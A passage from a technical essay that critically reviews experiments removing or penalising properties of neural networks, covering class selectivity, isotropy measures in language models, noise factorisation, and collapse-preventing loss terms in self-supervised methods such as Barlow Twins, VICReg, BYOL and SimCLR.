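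Leavitt and Morcos trained a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and a ResNet20 and a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They used 20 seeds for every value of α.

| Network | Fall in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 1.6-fold (0.35 to 0.22) | Gain of 2.0 points |
| ResNet18 | 3-fold (0.35 to 0.12) | None detected |
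| ResNet20 | 2.5-fold | None detected |
| ResNet20 | About 20-fold | Loss of about 2 points |
| VGG16 | 5-fold | Loss of 0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 10-fold | Loss of about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest α tested. At α = 5, the ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. In the ResNet20, the reward also left many units permanently inactive, which might have explained the lower accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos therefore repeated the experiment with an activation function that prevents this. No units were permanently inactive in the repeat, but accuracy hardly recovered.

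They conclude that the selectivity a network learns by default can hold back its performance. The ResNet18's two-point gain is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because many penalties improve accuracy on new images by reducing overfitting. Rewarding selectivity hurt performance, so not every term built on the index produces the gain. But rewarding and penalising selectivity, the two signs of α, may have different side effects, so a placebo penalty with shuffled class labels would be a better control.

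### How large a loss the null results exclude

For the ResNet18, the 95% confidence intervals are 51.57% ± 0.18 without the penalty and 53.60% ± 0.13 at α = −1, so the gain is about 1.8 to 2.3 points.

These intervals also help estimate how large an effect the null results could have missed. The wider one implies a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.4 points. If the networks at α = −3 vary by the same amount, a difference of up to 0.26 points would not be significant in an ordinary t-test. The 90% interval around a loss of that size would extend to about 0.5 points. So the threefold reduction in selectivity probably lowered the ResNet18's performance by no more than half a point.

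The true limit is somewhat higher because Leavitt and Morcos corrected their p-values for the number of comparisons. This correction guards against false claims of a difference, but it also makes a null result easier to obtain. It is therefore better suited to testing whether selectivity affects accuracy than to showing that it doesn't, which would require an equivalence margin. The lack of a significant difference for the ResNet20 doesn't show how large a loss the data rule out. The design was at least fairly sensitive, since it detected a loss in the VGG16 on the same images at the weakest penalty.

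### Checking for relocation

A penalty on single units can fail through relocation, in which the property survives in a form or place that the penalty doesn't measure. Suppose unit 1 responds only to cats and unit 2 only to dogs, each with an activation of 1. Both have an index of 1. Now let the network mix them:

$$u_1 = 0.6h_1 + 0.4h_2, \qquad u_2 = 0.4h_1 + 0.6h_2.$$

A cat now produces activations of 0.6 and 0.4, and a dog produces 0.4 and 0.6. Both indices fall to 0.2, but the next layer can recover the original cat unit exactly as $3u_1 - 2u_2$. Adding a constant also lowers a unit's index. If the unit's averages change from 1 and 0 to 10 and 9, its index falls from 1 to 0.05, and the next layer can undo the change by subtracting 9.

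Leavitt and Morcos tested for such disguises with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear combinations of two sets of activations that correlate best. The resulting distance is zero if one set is an invertible linear transformation of the other, with or without an added constant. Networks with different seeds are never that similar, so Leavitt and Morcos used the distances among the 20 networks trained with the same penalty (190 pairs) as a baseline. They compared these with the distances between those networks and the 20 unpenalised ones.

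Penalised networks were further from unpenalised networks than from each other at every α in the ResNet20, and at every α except −0.1 in the ResNet18. The gap grew with the strength of the penalty. If the penalty had only disguised selectivity linearly, the two sets of distances would have been alike, so the results rule that out. However, the representations could have changed in ways unrelated to selectivity.

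In a more direct check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation of its activations that gives the highest average selectivity. They fitted the rotation on validation images and measured selectivity on test images. Selectivity after this rotation also fell as the penalty grew, so most of it had not simply moved to other directions. In the last two convolutional layers, near the output, it hardly changed, so some selectivity there probably did move. They call the result an upper bound, although a numerical search can miss the best rotation.

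A second measure of selectivity, precision, also fell under the penalty. For Tiny ImageNet, precision is the largest share of a unit's 50 most activating images that belongs to a single class. If 20 of them are goldfish and no other class has more, precision is 0.4. Precision depends only on how the activations rank the images, so adding a constant to the activations can't change it.

The evidence that networks can do without selectivity is therefore stronger for early and middle layers than for late ones. Penalising only a few layers at a time also supports this. Penalising only the first three layers improved the ResNet18's accuracy and had little or no effect on the ResNet20's. Penalising only the last three raised the ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point, over a narrow range of α, and lowered the ResNet20's.

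The result also applies only to selectivity for single classes. CIFAR-10 has six classes of animal and four of vehicle. A unit that responds equally to all the animals and to no vehicles has $\mu_{max} = 1$ and $\mu_{-max} = 5/9$, so its index is only 0.29. After the 2.5-fold reduction, the average index in the ResNet20 was about 0.09. With an average that low, few units could respond to only one class, but nearly a third could still be perfect animal detectors. After the 20-fold reduction, far fewer could be. The index also does not measure selectivity for simpler features, such as edge orientation. All the networks were convolutional image classifiers, and a similar test on a language model would need a different target, such as a pattern of attention.

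### Selectivity at the start of training

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, 2023) applied the same penalty to a larger network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In early and middle layers, selectivity rises sharply during the first epoch and falls back over the next few. The researchers penalised selectivity only in these layers, with five seeds per condition, and varied when the penalty began.

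At α = −1, the penalty made little difference whenever it started, which fits the earlier results. At α = −20, networks penalised from the first step did much worse, while those penalised from the end of the first epoch or later did almost as well as unpenalised ones. The smaller ResNet18 and ResNet34 also did worse with a penalty from the first step than with one from epoch 5. A penalty that begins later can therefore give a null result even if selectivity matters at the start of training.

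Ranadive and colleagues conclude that early selectivity is necessary for successful training, but another of their experiments counts against the strongest reading of this. When they applied the penalty for the first four epochs and then removed it, the network caught up by about epoch 20, even though it had missed the early rise in selectivity. The network failed to recover within 60 epochs only when the penalty began at the first step and stayed on.

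The damage might also come from a side effect of the penalty on a network that has barely begun to learn. With 1,000 classes, the classification loss starts near $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. At α = −20, an average index of 0.35 would add 7 to the loss, so the penalty could be as large as the classification loss from the first step. Rewarding selectivity early also impaired training, and both changes made the network predict a few classes too often during the first epochs. This suggests that any strong disturbance at that stage might do harm. A placebo penalty with equally large gradients would help to distinguish this explanation from a specific need for selectivity.

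The choice of outcome also matters, because selectivity can be unnecessary for ordinary test accuracy and still affect how a network fails. Ranadive and colleagues cite a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos, which found that rewarding selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to cause mistakes), while penalising it made them more robust to natural disturbances.

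### Isotropy and average cosine similarity

The most common measure in research on isotropy did not measure isotropy. A language model represents each token as a vector of activations. A collection of such vectors is isotropic if it varies equally in every direction, which means that its covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity. In models such as BERT and GPT-2, a few dimensions of these vectors vary far more than the rest.

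Many researchers considered anisotropy a defect that crowds the vectors into a narrow cone and limits what they can express. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, describe isotropy as desirable. They made the vectors of a pretrained BERT more isotropic without retraining the model. The correlation between the model's ratings of sentence similarity and human ratings rose from 0.54 to 0.74.

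The usual measure was the average cosine similarity of pairs of vectors, which is 1 if they all point the same way. CosReg, a penalty introduced in 2019, adds this average to the loss to encourage isotropy. But if $\hat{x}_i$ is the $i$th of $M$ vectors, scaled to length 1, then

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_i \sum_j \hat{x}_i \cdot \hat{x}_j = \left\| \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \hat{x}_i \right\|^2.$$

The right-hand side is the squared length of the average direction. It shows whether the vectors lie mostly on one side of the origin, not how they are spread around their mean. CosReg leaves out the pairs with $i = j$, which only contribute a constant.

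Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, use a measure based on the covariance matrix instead. If $v_1, \dots, v_d$ are the variances along the principal directions, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{1}{d-1}\left[\frac{(\sum_k v_k)^2}{\sum_k v_k^2} - 1\right].$$

The fraction inside the brackets is roughly the number of directions that share the variance. It equals $d$ when they all vary equally and 1 when only one varies, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Three sets of four points show how the measures differ:

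| Points | Variances | Average cosine | IsoScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (11, 0), (9, 0), (10, 1), (10, −1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.995 | 1 |
| The same points with their mean subtracted | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (100, 1), (100, −1), (−100, 1), (−100, −1) | 10,000 and 1 | 0 | 0.0002 |

Average cosine similarity makes the perfectly isotropic points in the top row look like a narrow cone and the extremely stretched points in the bottom row look isotropic.

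A faulty measure can make isotropy appear to have effects that it doesn't have. The partition score, another common measure, also depends heavily on the mean. When Rajaee and Pilehvar subtracted the mean from the vectors of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, this score rose from 0.0000025 to 0.083, and the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.38. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the covariance matrix, so isotropy can't explain the improved correlation, despite the large rise in the partition score.

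Used as a training penalty, CosReg has the same problem. Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned three models with it and found that it moved the mean of the activations but did not make them more isotropic. IsoScore in the last layer was 0.004 to 0.007, which in 768 dimensions corresponds to variance shared among roughly four to six directions. Task scores were lower with CosReg than without it in 20 of 27 comparisons. Someone who trusted the cosine measure could take this as evidence that isotropy harms performance, although CosReg had not increased isotropy.

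### Testing isotropy with a better penalty

Rudman and Eickhoff built a penalty called I-STAR on their own measure:

$$\text{loss} = L + \lambda\,(1 - \text{IsoScore}).$$

A positive λ encourages isotropy and a negative λ discourages it. Training uses small batches, and a batch with fewer vectors than dimensions makes activations look less isotropic than they are. The method therefore combines each batch's covariance matrix with one computed from 250,000 token vectors and updated after every epoch. Leaving out this correction lowered performance on one task by up to 6%.

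They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine language tasks, using λ = −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5 and five seeds per condition. The best value was negative for every model and task, so discouraging isotropy worked better than encouraging it, contrary to the older view. Because the search did not include λ = 0, it doesn't show whether discouraging isotropy works better than doing nothing. That depends on the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, which is less clear.

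Against ordinary fine-tuning, I-STAR scored higher in 21 of the 27 comparisons, lower in five and the same in one. The median gain was only 0.29 points. On QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question, the three models gave three different results (accuracy ± standard deviation):

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | I-STAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALBERT | 90.28% ± 0.42 | 91.41% ± 0.43 |
| BERT | 89.49% ± 0.30 | 89.51% ± 0.69 |
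| DistilBERT | 87.40% ± 0.34 | 86.25% ± 0.32 |

I-STAR also had an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning because it had more settings to tune. Rudman and Eickhoff tried six values of λ and four of the setting that controls the covariance correction, and ordinary fine-tuning has neither setting. Choosing the best of more settings tends to produce a higher score even if the penalty does nothing. The comparison between positive and negative λ doesn't have this problem, since both sides had the same number of settings. There is therefore better evidence that encouraging isotropy hurts fine-tuning than that discouraging it helps.

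Even the better-supported claim is incomplete, because the experiment doesn't show how well a model with isotropic late layers would perform. A positive λ mainly changed the early layers, while the later ones stayed far from isotropic. Rudman and Eickhoff take this as a sign that the model needs anisotropy in its last layers to make decisions. The penalty may also have been too weak there, since they calculated it from all the layers together. They also point out that fine-tuning has to change a model quickly, and that applying the penalty throughout pretraining might give a different result.

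### Later and conflicting evidence on isotropy

Processing a fine-tuned model's activations to make them more isotropic usually lowers its performance, but this is only weak evidence about isotropy. Rajaee and Pilehvar deleted the 12 directions in which a fine-tuned BERT's activations varied most, and the model's correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.844 to 0.821. Deleting the 700 of 768 directions with the least variance left the correlation at 0.829. Fine-tuning had apparently concentrated information about the task in the dominant directions, so deleting them removed that information as well as making the activations more isotropic.

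Encouraging isotropy during training has also improved performance. In *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to recognise what a user wants from a short request. They then froze the model and tested how well a simple classifier could use its representations to recognise new kinds of request, given two examples of each. A penalty that pushed the correlations between dimensions towards zero raised accuracy on banking requests from 80.4% to 83.9%. Adding a contrastive penalty, which pulls together two versions of the same request and pushes different requests apart, raised it to 85.2%. Performance was best at moderate levels of isotropy.

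Part of the conflict with I-STAR may arise because the two studies tested different things. Rudman and Eickhoff tested models on the tasks the models were fine-tuned for, and cite a 2024 argument that isotropy interferes with the tight clusters a classifier needs. Zhang and colleagues tested models on new classes, for which clusters built around the old classes may be less useful.

The penalties also differ, because a correlation matrix doesn't measure how much each dimension varies. Activations can therefore have uncorrelated dimensions and still be far from isotropic. When Zhang and colleagues penalised the full covariance matrix, which also penalises unequal variances, accuracy on banking requests was only 82.2% to 82.6%. That is still better than no penalty, but it suggests that reducing correlations helped more than making the activations fully isotropic.

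In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models that varied in size, amount of data and training settings. They focused on the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the last layer's activations into next-token predictions. The best models often had a high effective rank, but models with 28 million weights and nearly the same loss had ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum. Isotropy and cosine measures predicted performance no more reliably than effective rank did.

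Training settings can explain much of the association. Larger batches raised effective rank, and lower weight decay reduced it, without consistent effects on performance. Earlier researchers had blamed low rank for the performance that small Pythia models lost late in training. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model of similar design whose rank fell substantially without this loss. Low rank was more closely related to damage from compression, as models with very low rank suffered most when the researchers reduced the numerical precision of their weights. The study did not penalise any of these measures directly, so it is stronger evidence that they are poor predictors of performance than that they have no causal effect.

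Researchers still don't agree on how to measure isotropy, as *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) notes. The paper subtracts the mean before calculating average cosine distance. This removes the influence of the mean, but the stretched points in the table above already have a mean of zero, so they would still look isotropic. The paper sensibly reports alternative measures too.

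### Noise, class signals and the choice of outcome

Kirti and Zylberberg had a better-defined target but found it hard to change one property at a time. They applied two penalties to the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18. The noise penalty keeps irrelevant variation out of the class directions, which promotes what they call signal-noise factorisation. The orthogonality penalty makes those directions perpendicular, which promotes signal-signal factorisation.

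The motivation was a theory that gives a lower bound on a network's error. With plenty of training data, the bound depends only on

$$\frac{1}{f} + \frac{1}{s} - 1,$$

where $f$ measures signal-signal factorisation and $s$ measures signal-noise factorisation. Raising either one lowers the bound. But a lower bound only limits how small the error can be, so the theory doesn't guarantee that accuracy will improve.

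On clean images of blood cells, accuracy was about 0.4 points lower with the noise penalty than with weight decay alone, a difference of 13 of the 3,421 test images. Kirti and Zylberberg call the two results statistically indistinguishable but say they ran no formal tests. A t-test on their figures gives p ≈ 0.03, and the 90% interval for the drop in accuracy runs from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The networks would count as equivalent with a margin of one point but not half a point, and three seeds are too few to rely on either result.

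The three-point gain on corrupted images is an average over 55 versions of the test set, one for each combination of 11 corruption types and five severity levels. Its 90% interval is about 1.5 to 4.7 points. The gain was largest for out-of-focus images, at 5.7 points. Tests on clean images alone would not have shown this benefit.

Corrupted images also test the hypothesis better than clean ones. The penalty is meant to protect class information from irrelevant variation, and clean test images contain little variation that the network hasn't already learned to handle. When a property is supposed to help under particular conditions, researchers should measure performance under those conditions, and choose them before seeing the results. Otherwise they can easily try many kinds of corruption until one shows a gain.

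The penalty moved the noise instead of eliminating it. With the noise penalty, the changes that corruption caused in the activations had an effective rank of about 25, compared with 11 under weight decay alone, but most of them lay outside the directions that carry class information. Kirti and Zylberberg then used separate validation images to find the ten directions in which corruption changed the activations most. Deleting these directions raised accuracy on corrupted test images from 60.9% to 69.3% in the networks with the noise penalty, while the same procedure lowered accuracy in the other networks. Moving a property instead of removing it would undermine a test of whether the property is necessary, but this penalty was meant to move the noise.

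The comparison between the two penalties is harder to interpret because each changed more than its own target. On the everyday photographs of CIFAR-100, each penalty raised both $f$ and $s$, and the orthogonality penalty raised both more.

The formulas suggest one way this could happen. With a single class direction, let $p$ be the power of the class signal along it and $n$ the variance of the noise along it. The definitions then reduce to

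$$s = \frac{p}{n}, \qquad \text{noise penalty} = pn.$$

If $p$ rises from 1 to 4 while $n$ stays at 1, both $s$ and the noise penalty rise from 1 to 4. The network can also reduce this penalty by weakening the class signal, which lowers $s$. The orthogonality penalty pushes every class's signal towards a fixed strength, so it can raise $s$ by strengthening the signals even if the noise stays the same.

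If a higher $s$ were enough to improve accuracy, the orthogonality penalty should have helped most on the photographs. Instead, test accuracy fell with that penalty and rose slightly with the noise penalty. Perhaps $s$ is not the property that matters, or perhaps forcing the class directions apart did more harm than the higher $s$ did good. Comparing only the two penalties can't show which explanation is right. A better test would be to train networks at several strengths of both penalties, separately and together, and compare those with similar $s$ but different $f$.

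## Removing loss terms in self-supervised learning: collapse and redundancy

Self-supervised learning, which trains networks on unlabelled data, is well suited to removal tests because its losses often include terms meant to prevent a specific failure. Removing such a term shows whether anything else in training also prevents that failure.

### Joint-embedding training and how it fails

Joint-embedding methods train a network to produce similar outputs for distorted copies of the same image, called views, made for instance by cropping the image and changing its colours. An encoder turns each view into a vector, and a few more layers, called the projector, turn that vector into another one. The loss compares the projector outputs. After training, researchers usually discard the projector and use the encoder output for other tasks.

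To judge the result, researchers freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its output. Unless noted, the accuracies below are from this test on ImageNet, where random guessing among the 1,000 classes gives 0.1%.

A loss that measures only the distance between views is zero if the network gives every image the same output, which makes the output useless. This is called complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, the outputs differ between images but fill only a few of the dimensions. Redundancy means the dimensions carry overlapping information, for instance because they are correlated. If all 128 output units always have the same value, the outputs lie on a line, so extreme redundancy is a form of dimensional collapse. Milder redundancy can exist even when every dimension is in use. Neural collapse, which occurs in classifiers trained with labels, is a different phenomenon.

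### Barlow Twins

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, introduced a loss with one term for similarity and one for redundancy. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, over the images in a batch, between unit $i$ of the projector output for one view and unit $j$ for the other view. The loss is

$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2.$$

The left-hand sum, the invariance term, is zero when every unit responds the same way to both views. The right-hand sum, the redundancy term, is zero when different units are uncorrelated.

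With both terms, accuracy after 300 epochs was 71.4%. The redundancy term alone gave 0.1%, which is chance. Uncorrelated outputs satisfy this term even if they contain no information about the image. The invariance term alone gave 57.3%, which is much worse than the full loss but far from complete collapse.

The invariance term prevents complete collapse because calculating the correlation involves subtracting each unit's batch average from its output and dividing by its standard deviation over the batch. A unit that gives every image the same output has no variation to correlate, so it can't reach $C_{ii} = 1$. To reach 1, a unit's output must vary between images and agree between views. But the term allows all the units to be copies of one another, since every $C_{ii}$ would still be 1. Without the redundancy term, the loss therefore rules out complete collapse but permits dimensional collapse,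 and accuracy doesn't show how many dimensions the network used.

Zbontar and colleagues also kept both terms and removed the normalisation, replacing correlations with covariances. Accuracy fell to 53.4%, a bigger drop than from removing the redundancy term. This version also lacked batch normalisation inside the projector, but removing that alone lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The coefficient $\lambda$ had been tuned for correlations, so retuning it might recover some of the lost accuracy. Even so, a researcher who tested only the two terms would have missed the normalisation, which matters at least as much.

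The same paper contains a clear interaction. Some other methods avoid collapse by treating their two branches differently. They put a predictor, a small extra network, on one branch, and apply a stop-gradient to the other, which means that training treats its output as a fixed target. Zbontar and colleagues added these to Barlow Twins:

| | No predictor | Predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No stop-gradient | 71.4% | 70.2% |
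| Stop-gradient | 70.5% | 61.3% |

Adding the stop-gradient lowers accuracy by 0.9 points, and adding the predictor lowers it by 1.2. If these effects were additive, the version with both would reach 69.3%, but it falls 8 points short of that. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap, because *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) reports a difference of less than 0.1 points between the best and worst of three runs of a closely related method.

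One possible reason is that, with both a predictor and a stop-gradient, every gradient reaching the encoder has to pass through the predictor, which can do some of the decorrelating itself and leave the encoder with less to learn. With only one of these additions, the encoder still learns directly through the branch without the predictor or, if only a stop-gradient is added, through the branch that remains open. Testing each addition separately, rather than in a factorial design, would suggest that both are nearly harmless.

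### VICReg

VICReg divides the work among three terms. For the projector outputs $Z$ and $Z'$ of the two views, its loss is

$$\lambda\, s(Z, Z') + \mu\,[v(Z) + v(Z')] + \nu\,[c(Z) + c(Z')].$$

The invariance term $s$ is the average squared distance between two views of an image. The variance term $v$ penalises any unit whose standard deviation over the batch is below 1. The covariance term $c$ adds up the squared covariances between different units and divides by the number of units.

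It is possible to predict from the formulas which failure each removal permits. Suppose the projector has two units, the batch has four images and both views of an image always give the same output. The terms for one view are:

| Outputs for the four images | Invariance | Variance | Covariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) for every image | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.78 |
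| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Constant outputs have no covariance, so without the variance term they have the lowest possible loss. Without the covariance term, copied units do. Bardes and colleagues found results that fit this after 100 epochs of training:

| λ (invariance) | μ (variance) | ν (covariance) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Collapse |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | Collapse |
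| 0 | 25 | 1 | Collapse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 57.5% |
| 25 | 25 | 1 | 68.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 68.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Collapse |

"Collapse" probably refers to two kinds of failure here. With $\lambda = 0$, the variance term would still heavily penalize constant outputs, so that network more likely produced varied outputs that were useless for classification.

Training with only the invariance term caused collapse in VICReg but gave 57.3% accuracy in Barlow Twins. The terms share a name, but the Barlow Twins version also requires each unit to vary, which VICReg enforces with a separate variance term. With both its invariance and variance terms, VICReg gets 57.5%. The close match is partly luck, since the two papers trained for different lengths of time, but it shows that comparing term removals across methods requires looking at the formulas.

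The coefficients also determine whether the covariance term helps or hurts. Adding it at full strength to a loss with $\lambda = \mu = 1$ collapses a network that otherwise reaches 57.5% accuracy, while adding it at one twenty-fifth the strength of the other terms raises accuracy by 11 points. Shrinking the outputs lowers the covariance penalty, as does decorrelating them, so too strong a penalty can cause the collapse that the loss as a whole is meant to prevent.

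A loss term can have the right minimum and still fail to prevent collapse. Bardes and colleagues point out that the variance term has to use the standard deviation rather than the variance. If a unit's standard deviation is $s$, penalties of $1 - s$ and $1 - s^2$ both reach zero at $s = 1$. The first has a slope of −1 however small $s$ becomes, but the second has a slope of $-2s$, which vanishes as the unit collapses, so the outputs still collapse with the squared version.

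### Batch normalisation in BYOL

The loss in BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent) has no repulsive, variance or redundancy term. An online network with a predictor takes one view of an image and predicts a target network's output for another view. The target network's weights are a moving average of the online network's. Constant outputs would minimise the prediction loss, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

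Batch normalisation was an obvious possible explanation. It standardises each unit's activations using the average and standard deviation over the batch, so a network's output for one image depends partly on the other images. In a 2020 blog post, Abe Fetterman and Josh Albrecht proposed that this amounts to a hidden form of the explicit contrastive term that methods such as SimCLR use to push the outputs for different images apart.

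The removal test seemed to confirm this. Richemond, Grill and colleagues (2020), in *BYOL works even without batch statistics*, removed every batch normalisation layer and found that BYOL learned nothing. They report that SimCLR still performed reasonably well. One would expect these results if BYOL had lost its only repulsive force and SimCLR had kept its own.

But batch normalisation has several effects. It lets images in a batch influence one another, and it gives activations a sensible scale at the start of training and maintains it later. Deep networks are hard to train from badly scaled weights, and Richemond and colleagues argue that the problem is worse in BYOL because a badly scaled target network also gives the online network poor targets to learn from. Removing the layers removes all these effects, so we can't tell from the failure which one mattered.

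Richemond and colleagues separated them with two further versions. One imitates only the initial effect of batch normalisation. Before training, they passed a single batch through the network and recorded the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ at each normalisation layer. They then replaced the layer with a trainable scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$. In most layers these started at

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad \beta = -\frac{\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \gamma x + \beta = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

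The last such layer in each block of the network started with a scale of zero instead. From then on, the network processed each image independently of the others.

The other version replaces batch normalisation throughout training with two methods that never compare images. Group normalisation standardises activations within groups of units for a single image, and weight standardisation does the same to the weights feeding each unit. These are the accuracies after 1,000 epochs:

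| Version of BYOL | Images in a batch affect one another during training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch normalisation | Yes | 74.3% |
| No normalisation | No | 0.1% |
| No normalisation, corrected initial scale | No | 65.7% |
| Group normalisation and weight standardisation | No | 73.9% |

The 65.7% accuracy refutes the claim that BYOL needs a hidden contrastive term to avoid collapse, because this network had no way to compare images and a collapsed network could not have reached that accuracy. The 73.9% accuracy refutes the further claim that BYOL needs batch statistics to perform competitively. Replacing batch normalisation settled the matter because it removed only the batch statistics and kept the useful side effects.

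The settings were not identical. For the corrected initial scale, Richemond and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 50 epochs instead of the first 10. For group normalisation, they cut weight decay to a fiftieth of its earlier value, raised the learning rate slightly and made the target network change more slowly. These changes don't weaken the case against the claim that batch statistics are necessary, because one working network without them is enough to refute it, however its settings were chosen. The changes would matter for estimating how much of BYOL's accuracy comes from batch normalisation. Similarly, the refutation doesn't need many seeds, but they would be needed to decide whether the remaining 0.4-point difference is real.

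These results don't rule out several weaker claims about batch normalisation. It matters a great deal in the original recipe, since removing it and changing nothing else ruins training. Correcting the initial scale still leaves a gap of 8.6 points, so it doesn't replace everything batch normalisation does, and some kind of normalisation during training may be needed for the best results. Batch normalisation might even have a contrastive effect in standard BYOL, where it could be one of several things that each prevent collapse. The replacement shows that BYOL can work without such an effect, but not that the effect is absent.

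The effect of removing batch normalisation may also depend on the optimiser. Fetterman and Albrecht saw collapse after removing it only from the projector and predictor, while Richemond and colleagues found that keeping it in the encoder was enough for high accuracy. They suggest the difference could come from using LARS, which rescales the step for each layer, instead of SGD.

### SimSiam with and without a substitute

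SimSiam is a simpler relative of BYOL whose two branches share weights, with no moving average. It keeps the predictor and the stop-gradient, and according to Zbontar and colleagues, SimSiam's creators found that it needs both to avoid collapse. Bardes and colleagues repeated some of the experiments that removed parts of SimSiam, then added VICReg's loss terms to the same networks. In this table, "batch normalisation" refers to the projector and predictor, not the encoder.

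| SimSiam with | No added term | Variance term | Variance and covariance terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop-gradient, predictor, batch normalisation | 67.9% | 68.1% | 67.6% |
| Stop-gradient, predictor | 35.1% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Stop-gradient only | Collapse | 56.8% | 66.1% |

Removing batch normalisation lowers accuracy by 33 points in ordinary SimSiam but by less than one point when the loss includes a variance term. Researchers could therefore correctly call batch normalisation essential or almost irrelevant, depending on which version they started from, because different things prevent collapse in the two networks.

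Adding the covariance term to the variance term lowers accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points in the networks with a predictor, but raises it by 9.3 points without the predictor. This suggests that the predictor and stop-gradient together already reduce redundancy, although neither is a loss term and SimSiam's loss has no term that penalizes correlations.

### Dimensional collapse in SimCLR

A loss can fail to prevent dimensional collapse even when it has a term that seems to forbid it. SimCLR's loss has a repulsive term that pushes the outputs for different images apart, which might be expected to spread them over every dimension. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR on ImageNet, examined the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional projector output, and found that the variance in some directions had fallen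 to zero.

They propose two mechanisms, which they analyse in linear networks. One is distortion that is too strong. For a network with a single weight matrix $W$, gradient flow on SimCLR's loss gives

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W(\Sigma_0 - \Sigma_1),$$

where $\Sigma_0$ measures how much the inputs vary between images and $\Sigma_1$ how much they vary between views of one image, both weighted by how similar the network's outputs are. In a direction where the distortions vary more than the images, $\Sigma_0 - \Sigma_1$ is negative. If it stays at −2, say, the weights in that direction shrink as $e^{-2t}$. Keeping views together then matters more than keeping images apart, and the network discards the direction.

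The other mechanism needs at least two layers and works even with weak distortions. Once the layers have aligned, their strengths $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ along a shared direction follow

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = \sigma_1\sigma_2^2\,x, \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = \sigma_2\sigma_1^2\,x,$$

where $x$ is the value of $\Sigma_0 - \Sigma_1$ in that direction. The difference $\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2$ never changes, just as the imbalance in the two-weight network didn't change without a penalty. If both strengths start at the same value $\sigma$ and $x$ is constant, they take $3/(8x\sigma^2)$ units of time to double. A direction that starts at 0.1 therefore takes 25 times as long to double as one that starts at 0.5. Weak directions can stay weak throughout training, even though the loss would fall if they grew.

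The projector changes where this happens. With a projector, Jing and colleagues found no such collapse in SimCLR's 2,048-dimensional encoder output, although the projector output had collapsed in some directions. When they trained SimCLR without a projector, the encoder output itself collapsed, and accuracy fell:

| Projector | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Two layers, nonlinear | 66.5% |
| One linear layer | 61.1% |
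| None | 51.5% |

Conflicting claims about whether a method suffers from dimensional collapse can therefore both be right if they refer to different layers. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the linear theory doesn't explain why a nonlinear projector protects the encoder.

### Redundancy reduction without a redundancy term

The SimSiam accuracy results suggest that the method reduces redundancy implicitly. Bardes and colleagues also measured redundancy directly, by averaging the squared correlations between units in the encoder output. This average was much lower in BYOL and SimSiam, which had no covariance term, than in VICReg without its covariance term. Adding variance and covariance terms to BYOL lowered the average further, so the implicit effect does not remove all the redundancy that an explicit term can.

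In *Beyond Pairwise Correlations*, Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues (2024) asked whether correlations between pairs of units are the right measure of redundancy. They compared three measures on the encoder output. Pairwise redundancy is the average size of the correlation between two units. Linear redundancy is the share of a unit's variance that a linear combination of all the other units can predict. Nonlinear redundancy uses a small neural network to make the prediction instead.

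These measures can disagree completely. Suppose 100 units are independent, each with variance 1, and a 101st unit is their sum divided by 10. Its correlation with each of them is 0.1, and the average correlation over all pairs is about 0.002. But any unit can be calculated exactly from the other 100, so linear redundancy is 1.

Eliminating every correlation would also remove the linear redundancy, but the units could still depend on each other nonlinearly. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and $x_3 = x_1x_2$. No pair is correlated and no linear formula predicts one unit from the others, but any two units determine the third. The redundancy term in Barlow Twins would be zero for these outputs.

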